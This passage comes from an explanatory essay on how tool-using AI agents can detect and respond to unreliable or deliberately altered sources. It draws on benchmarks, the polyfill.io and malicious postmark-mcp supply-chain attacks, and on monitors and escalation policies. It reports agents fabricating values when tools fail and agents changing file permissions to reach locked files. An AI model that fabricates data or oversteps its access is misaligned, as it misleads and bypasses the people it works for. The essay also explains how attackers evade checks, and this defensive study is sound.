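GPT-5.6 Sol's near-perfect result shows that a current model can make these calculations when given the numbers. The purchasing agent would first have to estimate the hazard rate, the API's error rates and the losses, which this benchmark doesn't test. Each model also played each scenario only once, so the results don't show how consistently a model would make the same choice.

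### Why agents check both too much and too little

The needless checks seem hard to reconcile with agents' uncritical use of ordinary tool results. Some models being more suspicious than others doesn't fully explain the contrast, since Claude Sonnet 5 bought 29 of the 32 needless checks but also adopted 59% of the false search answers in the experiment by Yang and colleagues described earlier.

A more likely explanation is how the tasks present checking. Chu and Huang tell the agent in the prompt that its partner may be unreliable, and they list a check among the possible actions. Chen's game is set up in much the same way. When an ordinary tool returns a plausible answer, nothing in the task suggests that it may be unreliable, so the agent has to think of checking it and work out how.

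Chu and Huang found evidence for this explanation in their benchmark. They matched seven scenarios in which an agent could buy an audit of a partner with seven in which it could learn about the partner by giving it work. Sonnet made the best first choice in all seven audit scenarios and in none of the others. In one of the other scenarios, the agent could reserve the travel routes suggested by two advisers at an expected cost of 1.837, or rely on one adviser at 1.860. Relying on one adviser was better in the long run because it showed whether that adviser's route worked, whereas reserving both showed only whether at least one did. Sonnet and Haiku reserved both routes, which saved a little immediately but raised the expected total cost from 8.68 to 9.28.

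Experience with a tool also reduces checking. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested six models on simple calendar, task-list and mail services. After an agent completed a task successfully, the service changed one detail without notice. For example, the calendar renamed the field "attendees" to "guests". If the agent still used the old name, the service accepted the request but saved the event without participants.

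When only the documentation listed a service's fields, agents new to the service looked at it before acting in every run. After one successful task, at most 6% of agents looked, whether or not the service had changed. With complete documentation available, new agents succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks, compared with 26% to 49% for agents with out-of-date experience. In a related test, more experience lowered success after a change, from 46% with one earlier task to 26% with ten.

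Much of this behaviour would be reasonable in normal use. If a service changes once a year, an agent that used it successfully an hour ago has little reason to read the documentation again. In the main experiment, the service had changed in half the runs with experience, which is far more often than an agent would normally expect. But about half the attempts with out-of-date experience failed even when checking needed no extra step, because the current tool definition in front of the agents listed "guests".

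Agents also seem to copy checking from earlier tasks. Xu and colleagues replaced the agent's own first task with a written example that ended by reading back the saved event. In the next task, 84% of agents did the same, compared with 30% after their own first task. Agents given the example succeeded 88% of the time after a change, compared with 46% for the others. An operator who wants to know how often an agent checks its sources should therefore test it after tasks it has done itself, without giving it a list of actions that includes "verify".

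## What if someone changes the source on purpose?

Someone who controls the exchange-rate API and profits from a wrong rate can wait for the day of the largest invoice to send one, whereas a bug is no more likely to appear on that day than on any other. They can also keep all the other rates correct and return the correct rate whenever a check seems likely. Each of these choices undermines one of the methods described so far.

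The first is learning from the record. In the hidden-state model, a correct report lowers the odds that the API is in the bad regime, because an API in that regime is right only 60% of the time. But an operator who is waiting for the right moment to commit fraud supplies correct rates as often as an honest one. The likelihood ratio is 1, so even 10,000 correct reports don't change the odds that the operator plans a fraud.

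Average reliability is also a poor guide. The month's 1,000 invoices might include 990 for $1,000 each and ten for $100,000 each. An operator who could recognise the large invoices, for example because the agent sends the amount with its request, could falsify the rates for only those ten. The API would still be right 99% of the time, but about half the money would go out at a false rate.

Some checks are also easy to recognise. Asking the API for an old rate that the company can look up in a bank statement is a good test for a fault, but a request for last month's rate doesn't look like a request for a payment due today. A dishonest operator can answer it correctly without losing anything.

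### Building up trust to exploit it

Reputation systems score traders or computers by their past conduct. In an on-off attack on such a system, a participant behaves well until its score is high, cheats, and then behaves well again until the score recovers.

Forgetting old reports makes this attack easier. Suppose an agent uses a source only while its estimated reliability is above 80%, and applies the forgetting factor of 0.9 described earlier. After a long clean record the estimate is 91.7%, and two false reports lower it to 75.8%. Three correct reports are then enough to bring it back above 80%. The agent can counter this by letting failures fade more slowly than successes. If the factor for failures is 0.99, recovery takes 18 correct reports. However, an honest provider then also needs longer to recover from an accident.

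The "evil demon" in the analysis of Dodge's sampling plan was an on-off attacker. It gave 50 correct rates so that full checking would end, then an average of 19 false ones before a 5% sample exposed it.

Even an attack that works only once can pay for years of good behaviour. Let V be the profit an operator expects from continuing to run the API honestly, and G the gain from one fraud, after which customers leave. If checks block a share f of the fraudulent payments, cheating pays when

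(1 − f) × G > V

Suppose V is $240,000, and an operator working with dishonest suppliers could divert G = $400,000 through false rates. An honest buyer would offer at most $240,000 for the API, but without checks a dishonest one could offer up to $400,000 and win the auction. Building a good record costs even less than buying the API, because customers pay for the honest service in the meantime. Checks would have to block at least 40% of the fraudulent payments to remove the incentive to cheat. A good record also tends to reduce checking, which makes the fraud more profitable.

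### polyfill.io: a new owner

Many websites used to load code from polyfill.io, a service that helped older browsers display modern pages. In February 2024 a little-known company called Funnull bought the domain. Every site that still loaded code from it then ran whatever Funnull sent, although nobody had edited the site.

Cloudflare, which runs infrastructure for millions of websites, acted solely because the service had changed owners. On 29 February, its *polyfill.io now available on cdnjs* (2024) explained the risk and offered a copy of the service under Cloudflare's control.

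On 25 June Sansec's *Polyfill supply chain attack hits 100K+ sites* (2024) reported that the domain was sending malicious code, which redirected some phone users to a betting site. The code ran only on certain phones and at certain hours. It stayed inactive for visitors who appeared to be site administrators and delayed running if the page used a web analytics service. A site owner who tested the page from an office computer would probably have found nothing wrong. Complaints on the project's GitHub page quickly disappeared.

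Cloudflare (2024) then searched the records of its own monitoring product and found matching scripts from 8 June, 17 days before Sansec's report but 100 days after Cloudflare's warning about the new owner. Anyone who relied on the code's past behaviour had no warning during those 100 days, because there was apparently no visible sign of a change yet.

The number of affected sites is uncertain. Sansec put it at 100,000, but according to cside's *The Polyfill.io web supply chain attack*, that was only the maximum number of results a search tool displayed. cside, which sells protection against such attacks, puts the real figure at over 490,000. The US Treasury sanctioned Funnull and stated that it had bought the code and maliciously altered it.

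### postmark-mcp: a new version

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. In September 2025 a developer published postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email through the commercial service Postmark. According to Koi, a security company, the first 15 versions worked properly, but version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent the developer a hidden copy of every email. Postmark said it had no connection with the package, and that the developer had impersonated it and built trust over those 15 versions.

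The Hacker News (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September. If both dates are right, the package was harmless for only about two days. Most of the trust must then have come from Postmark's name and the developer's profile, which showed a real name and legitimate projects. An agent or a developer who counted 15 good versions as 15 separate pieces of evidence would have greatly overestimated the strength of that record.

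Koi estimated that the package copied 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, but called this a guess. It assumed 1,500 downloads a week, with a fifth of them in active use. The Hacker News counted 1,643 downloads in total.

Koi says its automated monitoring flagged the new version because its behaviour had changed. Koi published its findings on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. The agents using the package had little chance of noticing, because every email reached its recipient and the tool correctly reported success. The developer later deleted the package from the public registry, but this didn't remove it from the computers where people had installed it.

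### Argentina: the same office, different figures

In 2007 the Argentine government intervened in the national statistics office, which publishes the inflation rate. The office kept its name and went on publishing, but its figures no longer matched actual price changes.

The economist Alberto Cavallo exposed the gap with data the government didn't control. For *Online and official price indexes* (Cavallo, 2013), he collected prices from the website of the largest supermarket in each of five Latin American countries between October 2007 and March 2011. Inflation calculated from these prices was close to the official rate in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, but nearly three times the official rate in Argentina. His later slides, *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (Cavallo, 2021), give Argentine averages for 2007 to 2011 of 20.1% a year online and 8.5% officially, a ratio of 2.4.

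The other four countries make the comparison convincing. Supermarket prices leave out rents and many services, so a gap in one country could have reflected a poor sample. The same method matched the official figures in those four countries, which made this explanation much less likely. According to his website Inflación Verdadera, Cavallo also published a food index for Argentina that used the statistics office's own methods from before 2007.

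A plausibility limit would have been little help. Inflation of 8.5% a year is about 0.7% a month, and 20.1% is about 1.5%. Neither monthly figure looks absurd, but over four years prices rise by 39% at the first rate and 108% at the second. If the online figures were right, a pension that rose with the official index would have lost a third of its purchasing power.

### Testing a tool by its behaviour

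Agents often choose tools by their descriptions, which anyone can copy. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, propose to identify a tool by its answers instead. The method has three steps:

1. When the operator first approves a tool, a program sends it up to 512 valid test requests, called probes, and records the answers.
2. Before the agent uses the tool later, the program secretly chooses some of these probes and sends them again. If several tools claim to be the approved one, it sends the same probes to all of them.
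3. It compares the new answers with the recorded ones, ignoring details such as timestamps, and gives each tool an average distance from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).

The program accepts the tool with the smallest distance, but abstains if that distance is too large or if two tools are too close to tell apart.

The number of probes it needs depends mainly on the margin γ, the smallest gap in average distance between the genuine tool and any impostor. With N candidates, the nearest one is the right choice with a probability of at least 1 − δ if the number of probes m satisfies

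m > (2/γ²) × ln(2N/δ)

This requires 295 probes for one genuine tool and eight impostors, with a margin of 0.2 and a 5% risk of error. Ten times as many candidates would require only 410, but halving the margin to 0.1 would require 1,178. The formula assumes that the genuine tool is among the candidates and that probe results are independent.

When the program may abstain, the bound covers the chance that it decides and is wrong, not the share of its decisions that are wrong. A program that decided in only 10% of cases could be wrong in half of those decisions and still stay within a 5% bound.

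If an impostor has replaced the genuine tool, the agent can compare it only with the recorded answers. For a tool that always answers the same way, 512 probes guarantee a 95% chance of refusing a replacement only if the replacement's average distance is above 0.12. With seven probes, the distance would have to be above 1.03, which is impossible, so seven probes provide no such guarantee.

In 450 simulated cases, each with eight impostor tools that had the same description as the genuine one, the method picked the genuine tool 95.6% of the time when it had to choose. Methods that used only the descriptions did about as well as guessing, which succeeds 11% of the time. Checking whether the answers were identical worked just as well in these cases, so the benefit came from comparing behaviour rather than from the distance measure used.

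Chen and colleagues then had an agent do 16 tasks with calculators and unit converters that they had secretly replaced. They repeated the agent's calls on the genuine tools to see which values were wrong.

| Test before use | Wrong values the agent received | Tasks affected | Probe calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 15 of 16 | 0 |
| Average distance, up to 512 probes | 20 | 9 of 16 | 126,428 |
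| Identical answers, up to 32 probes | 22 | 8 of 16 | 8,412 |

The simpler test needed far fewer probes because the altered converters changed only one part of each answer. The simpler test counts such an answer as completely wrong, while the average distance counts it as only slightly different. Neither test refused a genuine tool. The benchmark's task-success score was 100% with and without the wrong values, so an operator watching only that score would have missed the problem.

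All the wrong values that remained with 512 probes came from two replacements that had matched every recorded answer. One calculates the determinant of a matrix that the agent has stored under a name. The automatic probes used names that nobody had stored, so the genuine tool and the replacement both reported that the matrix didn't exist. The other converts several quantities at once. The program could generate only seven different probes for it, and none used a conversion that the replacement had altered. Repeating the same probes would never have exposed either replacement. Detecting them requires a test that stores a matrix before requesting its determinant, and probes that cover every type of conversion.

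Keeping the probes secret matters as well as covering many requests. If an impostor answers correctly on a share ρ of the possible requests, the chance that m random probes all miss its wrong answers is ρᵐ. At ρ = 90%, that is 43% with eight probes and 3% with 32. At ρ = 99%, 32 probes still miss them 72% of the time. If the attacker knows the probes, ρ is effectively 100% on that set. In the tests, a fixed, known set failed to expose such an impostor however many probes it contained.

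The researchers built all the replacements themselves, so it's unclear how well the method would work against a real attacker. The method also suits calculators better than live data. An exchange-rate API should give a new answer each day, so the recorded answers can test only its historical rates. A dishonest operator can leave those correct. The method also would not have detected postmark-mcp's hidden copies, because the tool's answers stayed the same.

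### What each defence can show

Several common defences only establish that the code or the operator is the same as before.

| Defence | What it shows | Can it detect wrong data? |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | The agent is using the same release of the code | No |
| Digital signature | The holder of a certain key approved the file or report, and nobody has altered it since | No |
| Alert on a new owner or tool definition | Someone else is in charge, or the tool's description has changed | No, but it can prompt a check |
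| Secret probes | The tool still gives the recorded answers | Yes, if the probes reach the change and the recorded answers were right |
| Random comparison with an independent source | The report agrees with other evidence | Yes, for the reports it covers |
| Limit on damage | Nothing about the source | No |

Pinning means refusing to update until someone approves the new version. It would have kept users of postmark-mcp on a harmless version, but it would also have left any old security flaws in place. It can't keep a remote API from changing, because the provider can change the program on its own computers. Locally installed tools can change too. When Chen and colleagues monitored 59 real tools for eleven weeks, seven began to answer differently under the same version number. Three changed after they were reinstalled, because their version numbers didn't specify which version of a library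 they depended on. Three others were weather tools with new data. None of the changes was evidence of malice, so a change in behaviour is a reason to investigate rather than proof of an attack.

A signature would not have helped in Argentina, because it would have proved only that the official inflation figures came from the statistics office, which they did. A signature also remains valid if the owner sells the company together with its key.

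Alerts about ownership changes address that gap, and in the polyfill.io case they could have given users 100 days to move. Most company sales are harmless, so dropping every provider that is sold would create a lot of unnecessary work. But when users can switch to a trustworthy copy with almost no effort, as they could here, switching is sensible even if the risk is small.

The agent can make its checks unpredictable by sending an ordinary request, receiving the rate, and only then deciding at random whether to compare it with a quote from the bank. The API's operator can't tell which requests will be checked, because the agent decides after the API has answered. If the agent checks 5% of rates, there is only a 36% chance that 20 false rates will all go undetected, but a 95% chance that a single one will. The agent should therefore check the largest payments every time and use random checks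 for the rest.

Limits on damage work even if nobody notices the change. In the earlier example, cheating became unprofitable once checks blocked 40% of the fraud. It would also be unprofitable without any checks if customers capped their payments so that one fraud brought in less than $240,000. Similarly, an email system that delivered only to approved recipients would have stopped the hidden copies. But a cap on each payment doesn't limit the total if the operator can cheat many times, so the company also needs to cap how much it pays out between checks.

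## What should an agent do once it doubts a source, and who should decide?

An agent that has found two wrong exchange rates close together has good reason to doubt the API, but it still has invoices to pay. It has several options between fully trusting the source and dropping it.

| Response | Example for the purchasing agent | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Give the report less weight | Treat the next rate as 95% likely to be right instead of 99% | The source is still informative |
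| Seek a second source | Ask the company's bank for a quote | The second source's errors have different causes |
| Take only reversible steps | Schedule a payment that the company can cancel until the evening | Some action can't wait, but the final commitment can |
| Hold | Leave the invoice unpaid for now | Waiting costs little |
| Tell the user | Pay, and mark the payment as based on a doubtful rate | Someone will read the warning and can act on it |
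| Hand over | Pass the invoice and the evidence to an accountant | A person knows or can find out more than the agent |

An agent that gives a rate less weight shouldn't do so by averaging it with another rate, which is how the faulty won price got into the Synthetix feed. For a payment, a lower weight matters only when it changes which action has the lowest expected cost. With a 5% chance of an error, for example, the agent should hold the large invoice considered earlier but still pay an ordinary one.

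A reversible step can limit the damage from either kind of mistake. When the API reported that a currency had fallen from $0.20 to $0.12, the agent owed either $12,000 or $20,000, depending on which rate was correct. It could pay $12,000 first, then the other $8,000 if the bank confirmed the old rate. If the reported fall was false, the supplier would wait a day for part of the money, which is easier to put right than an $8,000 overpayment.

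### Rejection is only as good as the fallback

Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that withheld doubtful search results from an agent. For each search, the filter fetched two copies of the result, either of which could be corrupted. It accepted the result only if at least half of the distinct words across the two copies appeared in both. Otherwise, it sent the agent a message that there were no results.

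In the runs with Qwen2.5-7B, the filter never accepted a corrupted result. With 70% of results corrupted, it raised that model's score on HotpotQA by 5.9 points, but it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 4.8. This is likely because Llama could do very little without the search tool. With no results at all, it scored only 2.9, while Qwen scored 22.3.

The filter also threw away good data. With 30% of results corrupted, it accepted only 51%, close to the 49% chance that both copies were clean. It would still have accepted wrong results from an API with a lasting fault, because such an API gives the same wrong answer twice.

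Differences between questions support the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues grouped the questions by how often Qwen could answer them from memory. With 70% corruption, the filter raised the success rate by 28 points on the 72 questions Qwen could usually answer this way. On the 220 it never answered correctly from memory, the rate fell by 3 points, which could be chance. They call this evidence directional because the results did not consistently meet the statistical threshold they had set in advance.

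The fallback can also be a person, as it was on Air France flight 447. On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic on autopilot. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected, which was a sound response to bad data, but the pilots then had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had not been trained to do. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. Although the airspeed readings were wrong for only about the first minute after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

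The procedure for unreliable airspeed was to set a known nose angle and engine power, which keeps an aircraft flying safely without a speed reading. The crew did not apply it. A rule for rejecting bad data then made things worse. The stall warning used sensors that measured the angle of the airflow, and the system treated their readings as invalid whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots. The warning therefore stopped while the aircraft was deep in the stall, and came back when the pilot did the right thing and briefly lowered the nose.

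A good fallback, then, must work without the source in doubt, and whoever takes over must have practised using it. For the purchasing agent, the obvious fallback is the last rate the bank confirmed. Suppose the previous day's rate is within half a percent of the market on 85% of days. It is safer to pay at that rate than to use an API that is right 60% of the time, but an API that is right 99% of the time would be safer still. In a week when the currency is collapsing, yesterday's rate might be right only 10% of the time, and even the faulty API would be better. The company can estimate these figures from its own records before it needs them.

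### What prompts have achieved

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the agent's prompt. Yang and colleagues tried three such instructions on six models. The first was to compare tool results with the model's own knowledge and the constraints of the task, the second was to verify conflicting results with more tool calls, and the third was to report conflicts and explain the basis for the answer.

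| Instruction | False search answers adopted | Accuracy with correct search results | False sub-agent claims adopted | Accuracy with correct sub-agent summaries | Wrong calculations adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 94.2% | 39.0% | 68.1% | 40.2% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 90.9% | 29.3% | 63.7% | 31.2% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 94.2% | 35.2% | 69.9% | 30.4% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 93.3% | 38.0% | 66.4% | 38.6% |

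For search and the sub-agent, the instruction to compare reduced adoption the most, but it also made the models reject more correct information. With search, it prevented 7.8 false answers per 100 false results and lost 3.3 correct answers per 100 correct results. Even if every false answer it prevented became a correct one, the instruction would improve accuracy only if about 30% or more of the search results were false, and few companies would keep a tool that unreliable. The instruction to verify helped somewhat less with search but barely reduced accuracy, so it is the better default, although it leads to more tool calls, which take time and money.

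Kraishan found no benefit from a similar idea. In 480 additional trials with two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, Kraishan added a line to the prompt asking the agent to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what it expected. The share of problems noticed rose by 0.6 percentage points for the ordinary version and 2.5 for the reasoning version, and both increases could be due to chance. The share of quiet failures noticed went from 60.6% to 59.6%.

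*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* tested an instruction telling agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value. With the instruction, fabricated answers fell from 17.3% to 13.7% of faulty runs, with almost no loss of correct answers. Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% when the system denied permission, but rose from 38% to 40% when a tool returned partial data.

The largest effect came from a prompt that Ye added to the test in which the working group of tools changed without warning. The prompt told the agent to keep using whichever tool had succeeded most recently, to switch to another group as soon as that tool failed, and to avoid mixing groups.

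| Model | Set-shifting accuracy, normal prompt | With the added prompt | Turns without a call to a newly working group, normal prompt | With the added prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61% | 52% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34% | 44% |

In one DeepSeek run, the agent tried a tool from the group that had just stopped working, then one from the oldest group, then one from the new group, which succeeded. From then on it used only the new group. GPT-5.5's rise from 0.14 to 0.86 overstates the practical gain, because the agent had already completed most turns by calling several groups at once. The prompt made no real difference to MiMo's accuracy, and the agent missed the new group more often.

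### Why similar prompts had such different effects

What the agent already knew helps explain these results. Ye's tools returned an error when they failed, so the agent didn't have to discover the problem, and the prompt only had to tell it what to do next. The instruction not to fabricate also worked best when the agent had already received an error message. It couldn't help an agent that mistook half a sales file for the whole file, because that agent didn't think it was inventing anything.

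Prompts can also help with a quiet failure if the model has other evidence against the result. Some of the models that accepted wrong calculations had already written the correct value in their reasoning. The instruction to verify gave them a reason to redo the calculation, and adoption of wrong results fell by about ten points. With search, where the models were less likely to know the answer, it fell by about five.

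Kraishan's instruction was vaguer, and the agent had to apply it while carrying out a longer plan. He contrasts his result with an earlier study by Sun and colleagues, in which a short warning did help models detect silent errors when they were asked to judge a single output. Kraishan's test covered only two models from one family and counted only problems that the agent mentioned, so it doesn't show that such prompts never work.

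Whether a prompt works also depends on the model. The two weaker models Ye tested failed to follow a rule that the two stronger ones followed almost perfectly. An operator should therefore test a prompt on the model that will run it, with both loud and quiet failures, and test it again after each change of model.

Ye's prompt would also be dangerous as a general rule. It makes sense when a working tool never fails, but if an API is right 99% of the time, an agent following the prompt would change providers after every accidental error. If failures gave no visible sign, the agent would never change providers.

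### Labels, training and steering

A provider could attach a reliability label to each result. Yang and colleagues added labels to false search results and told six models to consider the labels. The models adopted 70.3% of the false answers labelled "Low", compared with 74.9% of those labelled "High" and 75.4% of those with no label, so the "Low" label helped only slightly. Which source a label named made almost no difference. The models adopted 72.2% of the false answers labelled "Reuters" and 72.0% of those labelled "Reddit". The test doesn't show how often a mistaken "Low" label would make a model reject a correct result.

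Training had mixed effects on how often models adopted false results. Yang and colleagues trained three open-weight models on search questions, some with false results. Training on examples of successful answers, including ones that resisted false results, lowered adoption for one model and raised it for the other two. All three became less accurate when the search results were correct. Direct preference optimization, which shows the model pairs of answers and favours the one that resisted the false result, lowered adoption for all three, but by at most 4.7 percentage points, and that reduction came with a 1.7-point loss of accuracy. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers whether the results were true or false, largely preserved accuracy but lowered adoption for only one model. Larger training runs might do better.

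Activation steering changes the model's internal activity while it generates an answer. The researchers measured how this activity differed, on average, after wrong and correct calculations, then added the difference, multiplied by a chosen strength. At a moderate strength, Qwen3-30B adopted fewer wrong results and gave more correct answers, with no loss when the tool worked. The other two models also adopted fewer wrong results, but without a similar gain in accuracy. At the highest strength, all three became less accurate even when the tool's results were correct. A company that reaches its model through an API usually can't use this method.

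### Checks outside the agent

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* also describes a monitor, a second and stronger language model that watches the agent and can tell it to change course. In an early version, the monitor only judged whether the final answer looked fabricated. Of the 118 answers it rejected, 46 were wrong and 39 were correct.

The final version of the monitor first uses ordinary code to test whether the main values in the answer appear in any tool result, and to recalculate sums, averages and counts from the rows the agent retrieved. The language model then checks only whether the answer addresses the original question. If the monitor flags a problem, the agent may revise its answer once, so a false alarm doesn't necessarily mean losing a correct answer.

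Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of faulty runs, and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Claude Haiku 4.5, however, gave 5.7 points fewer correct answers, along with 6.9 points fewer fabrications. Runs averaged 6.4 monitor calls, compared with the agent's own 11 steps. With the code checks alone, 54.7% of answers were correct and 13.4% were fabricated, so an operator could get much of the benefit without the second model's final check.

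The monitor helped least with partial data, where fabrications fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It normally activates after an error, and in 224 of the 324 runs with partial data it never acted. If a tool returns half the rows, their sum passes the recalculation because it matches the data the agent received. Detecting the missing half requires information from outside the reply, such as the number of rows the file should contain.

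*RSure-Agent* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checks each result earlier, before the agent reads it. The system answers questions about satellite and aerial images with tools that detect objects, measure areas and calculate quantities such as temperature. Each tool must return evidence of how it reached its result, such as the outline of every object it counted. A program checks that the evidence is complete. A separate copy of the model then compares the evidence with the image and accepts the result, rejects it or requests more evidence.

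The system also gives the checking model a reliability score for that tool on that type of task, calculated from a record of 10,795 earlier calls using the Beta estimate described earlier. One tool for counting objects scores 0.975, while the tool for detecting changes between two images scores 0.321, so the checking model examines the second tool's evidence more strictly. On EarthBench, one of three sets of test questions, accuracy with GPT-5 rose from 64.9% to 66.9% with the checks alone and to 68.1% with the scores as well. The complete system used 19% more text and took 4% longer per question.

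Unlike most of the experiments described so far, this one dealt with errors that the tools made naturally. Without the checks, at least one wrong result reached the final answer in 93% to 97% of the tasks that contained one. The checks lowered this to 70% to 76%, so most of the affected tasks still failed.

The system calculates the scores once and never updates them, so they would not reveal a regime change. A tool that broke the next day would keep its score of 0.975. The system also counts every call in a task as a failure if the final answer was wrong, so a reliable tool can get a low score because of another tool's mistake. An operator could instead update the scores from direct checks and use a hidden-state model to allow for changes.

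### Who should make the decision?

The best argument for leaving the decision to the model is that it can interpret evidence nobody planned for. In one test by Liu and colleagues, a tool measured the area of small vehicles as 507 square metres. The program's checks found no error, but the checking model detected that the outline included a swimming pool. The corrected area was 34 square metres. A model could similarly connect a strange exchange rate with a news report about currency controls. The argument is weaker when the model has to estimate the costs and probabilities itself. GPT-5.6 Sol did not have to do this when it made near-perfect choices about imperfect partners.

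Fixed rules are attractive because they work the same way every time. A circuit breaker, for example, is a program that stops sending requests to a service after too many failures, and later allows a few test requests before reopening the connection. An operator can test it in advance, it needs very little computing power, and text in a tool's reply can't change its limit. A conventional breaker counts error messages and timeouts, so it misses failures that produce neither, but an operator can connect it to the results of checks instead. Fixed rules can fail in situations their designers did not foresee. The minimum price in the LUNA feed and the cutoff in the Air France stall warning both rejected true readings when those readings were most needed.

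A human operator can do things that neither the model nor a rule can, such as calling the supplier or agreeing on a later payment date. More importantly, the company bears the loss, so its staff should decide how much risk to accept. An agent's technical success doesn't show that the risk was acceptable. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* reports a test in which agents were allowed to change the permissions on files they couldn't read, and DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 10% to 82%. In a real company, someone might have locked those files for a good reason.

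People are slow, however, and they will stop reading warnings if they get too many. Suppose the purchasing agent flagged wrong and correct results at the same rates as the agents in Kraishan's test. In a month with 1,000 invoices and ten wrong rates, it would send about 271 warnings, six of them for wrong rates.

AI developers have published norms for how their models should treat tool outputs. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude tells the model to treat instructions in tool outputs and documents as information, not as orders, and to match its trust in an information channel to the channel's security. It also says that waiting for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile right before a destructive action. OpenAI's Model Spec likewise gives tool outputs no authority to instruct the model by default, and it favours actions that are easy to reverse.

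These norms mainly concern who may give the model instructions. A wrong exchange rate contains no instructions, so a model can follow the rule about them and still pay the wrong amount. Channel security doesn't solve this either, since even a fully secure connection can deliver last Friday's rate. The advice about irreversible actions is more useful here because it applies whatever the reason for the doubt.

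The three views are compatible if each decision goes to whoever is best placed to make it. Rules can count errors and enforce limits, the model can look for causes and gather evidence, and people can set the limits and handle exceptions. The model should be free to hold a payment on suspicion, but not to release one that a rule has stopped. This arrangement suits a company for which a needless hold does far less harm than a wrong payment. It would need to change where delay is the greater danger, as in Chen's escape game.

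### A policy for the exchange-rate agent

Suppose, as before, that a wrong rate costs $100 on an ordinary invoice and $1,000 on a large one. Holding a payment costs $20, and a bank quote, which gives the right rate, costs $5. The API is normally right 99% of the time.

A program outside the language model buys a bank quote for every large invoice and for a random 5% of the others, which it selects after the API has answered. It feeds the random results into the CUSUM score described earlier, which triggers an alarm at 9.21. The first wrong rate raises the score to 3.69, and the program then buys a quote for every payment until the score either returns to zero or reaches the alarm. If the API is healthy, the score usually returns to zero after eight correct rates, and the quotes cost $40. A healthy API sets off these extra checks about once every two months.

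If the API's accuracy has fallen to 60%, an average of 19 wrong payments go out before a random check finds the first error. The alarm then comes after about six more checks, during which the agent pays at the bank's rate. If the agent had kept checking at 5%, about 60 wrong payments would have gone out before the alarm. A second CUSUM, tuned to a 3% error rate, monitors for smaller changes.

The model may also request a quote whenever a rate looks odd, within a monthly budget of, say, $100. Without a budget, a model that doubted 27% of correct rates would spend about $1,300 a month on needless quotes.

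After an alarm, the program stops the agent from paying at the API's rate, with an exception for very small sums. If the error rate is 40%, the costs give these limits:

| Loss from a wrong rate | Bank quote available | No quote available |
|---|---|---|
| Below $12.50 | Pay at the API's rate | Pay at the API's rate |
| $12.50 to $50 | Pay at the bank's rate | Pay at the API's rate |
| Above $50 | Pay at the bank's rate | Hold |

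The exception for small sums needs a daily limit on the total, in case someone is manipulating the rates. The agent also looks for the cause. It can request past rates it already knows, check whether the rates between three currencies agree, and see whether the errors affect only one currency.

The program sends the accounts team one message with the wrong rates, the bank's quotes, the likely cause and a list of earlier payments to review. That list should go back at least to the last run of ten correct random checks, because an API with 60% accuracy would pass ten checks in a row only 0.6% of the time. If the program checks one invoice in 20, the list covers about 200 invoices or more.

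A person must take over if any of the following happens:

- The bank's quote and other independent evidence also disagree.
- The errors favour particular suppliers or large payments, or the API has a new owner.
- The cause is a change in the world, such as currency controls, so that another feed would not help.
- A payment has been on hold for more than one working day.

The program must not treat silence as approval, so if nobody responds, it keeps the payments on hold and alerts a second person. The team should also rehearse the procedure a few times a year, including how to make payments with the API switched off.

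Before trusting the API again, the company needs an explanation of the fault and evidence of a repair. The agent then requests the API's rates for 100 invoices while still paying at the bank's rate. Since the agent is already buying the bank's quotes, the trial adds only the cost of the API calls. It takes about three days, and the API passes if it gets at most one rate wrong. An API that is right 99% of the time passes 74% of trials, while a partly repaired one that is right 95% of the time passes 4%. Repeating the trial gives a healthy API that failed by bad luck another chance to pass, but it does the same for a faulty one, so a person should approve each repeat.

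The trial must include the kind of query that failed. A hundred correct euro rates are no evidence that the provider has repaired its ringgit rates. If ringgit invoices are rare, the agent should request extra ringgit rates for dates whose correct rates it already knows. After the API passes, a person approves its return. The agent uses it for ordinary invoices first and checks a random 20% of them for the next three months, because a source that has broken once may well break again.

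If the investigation finds that someone changed the rates on purpose, the company should return to the API only if someone else now controls it. Passing the trial is not enough in that case, because a dishonest operator would pass it easily.
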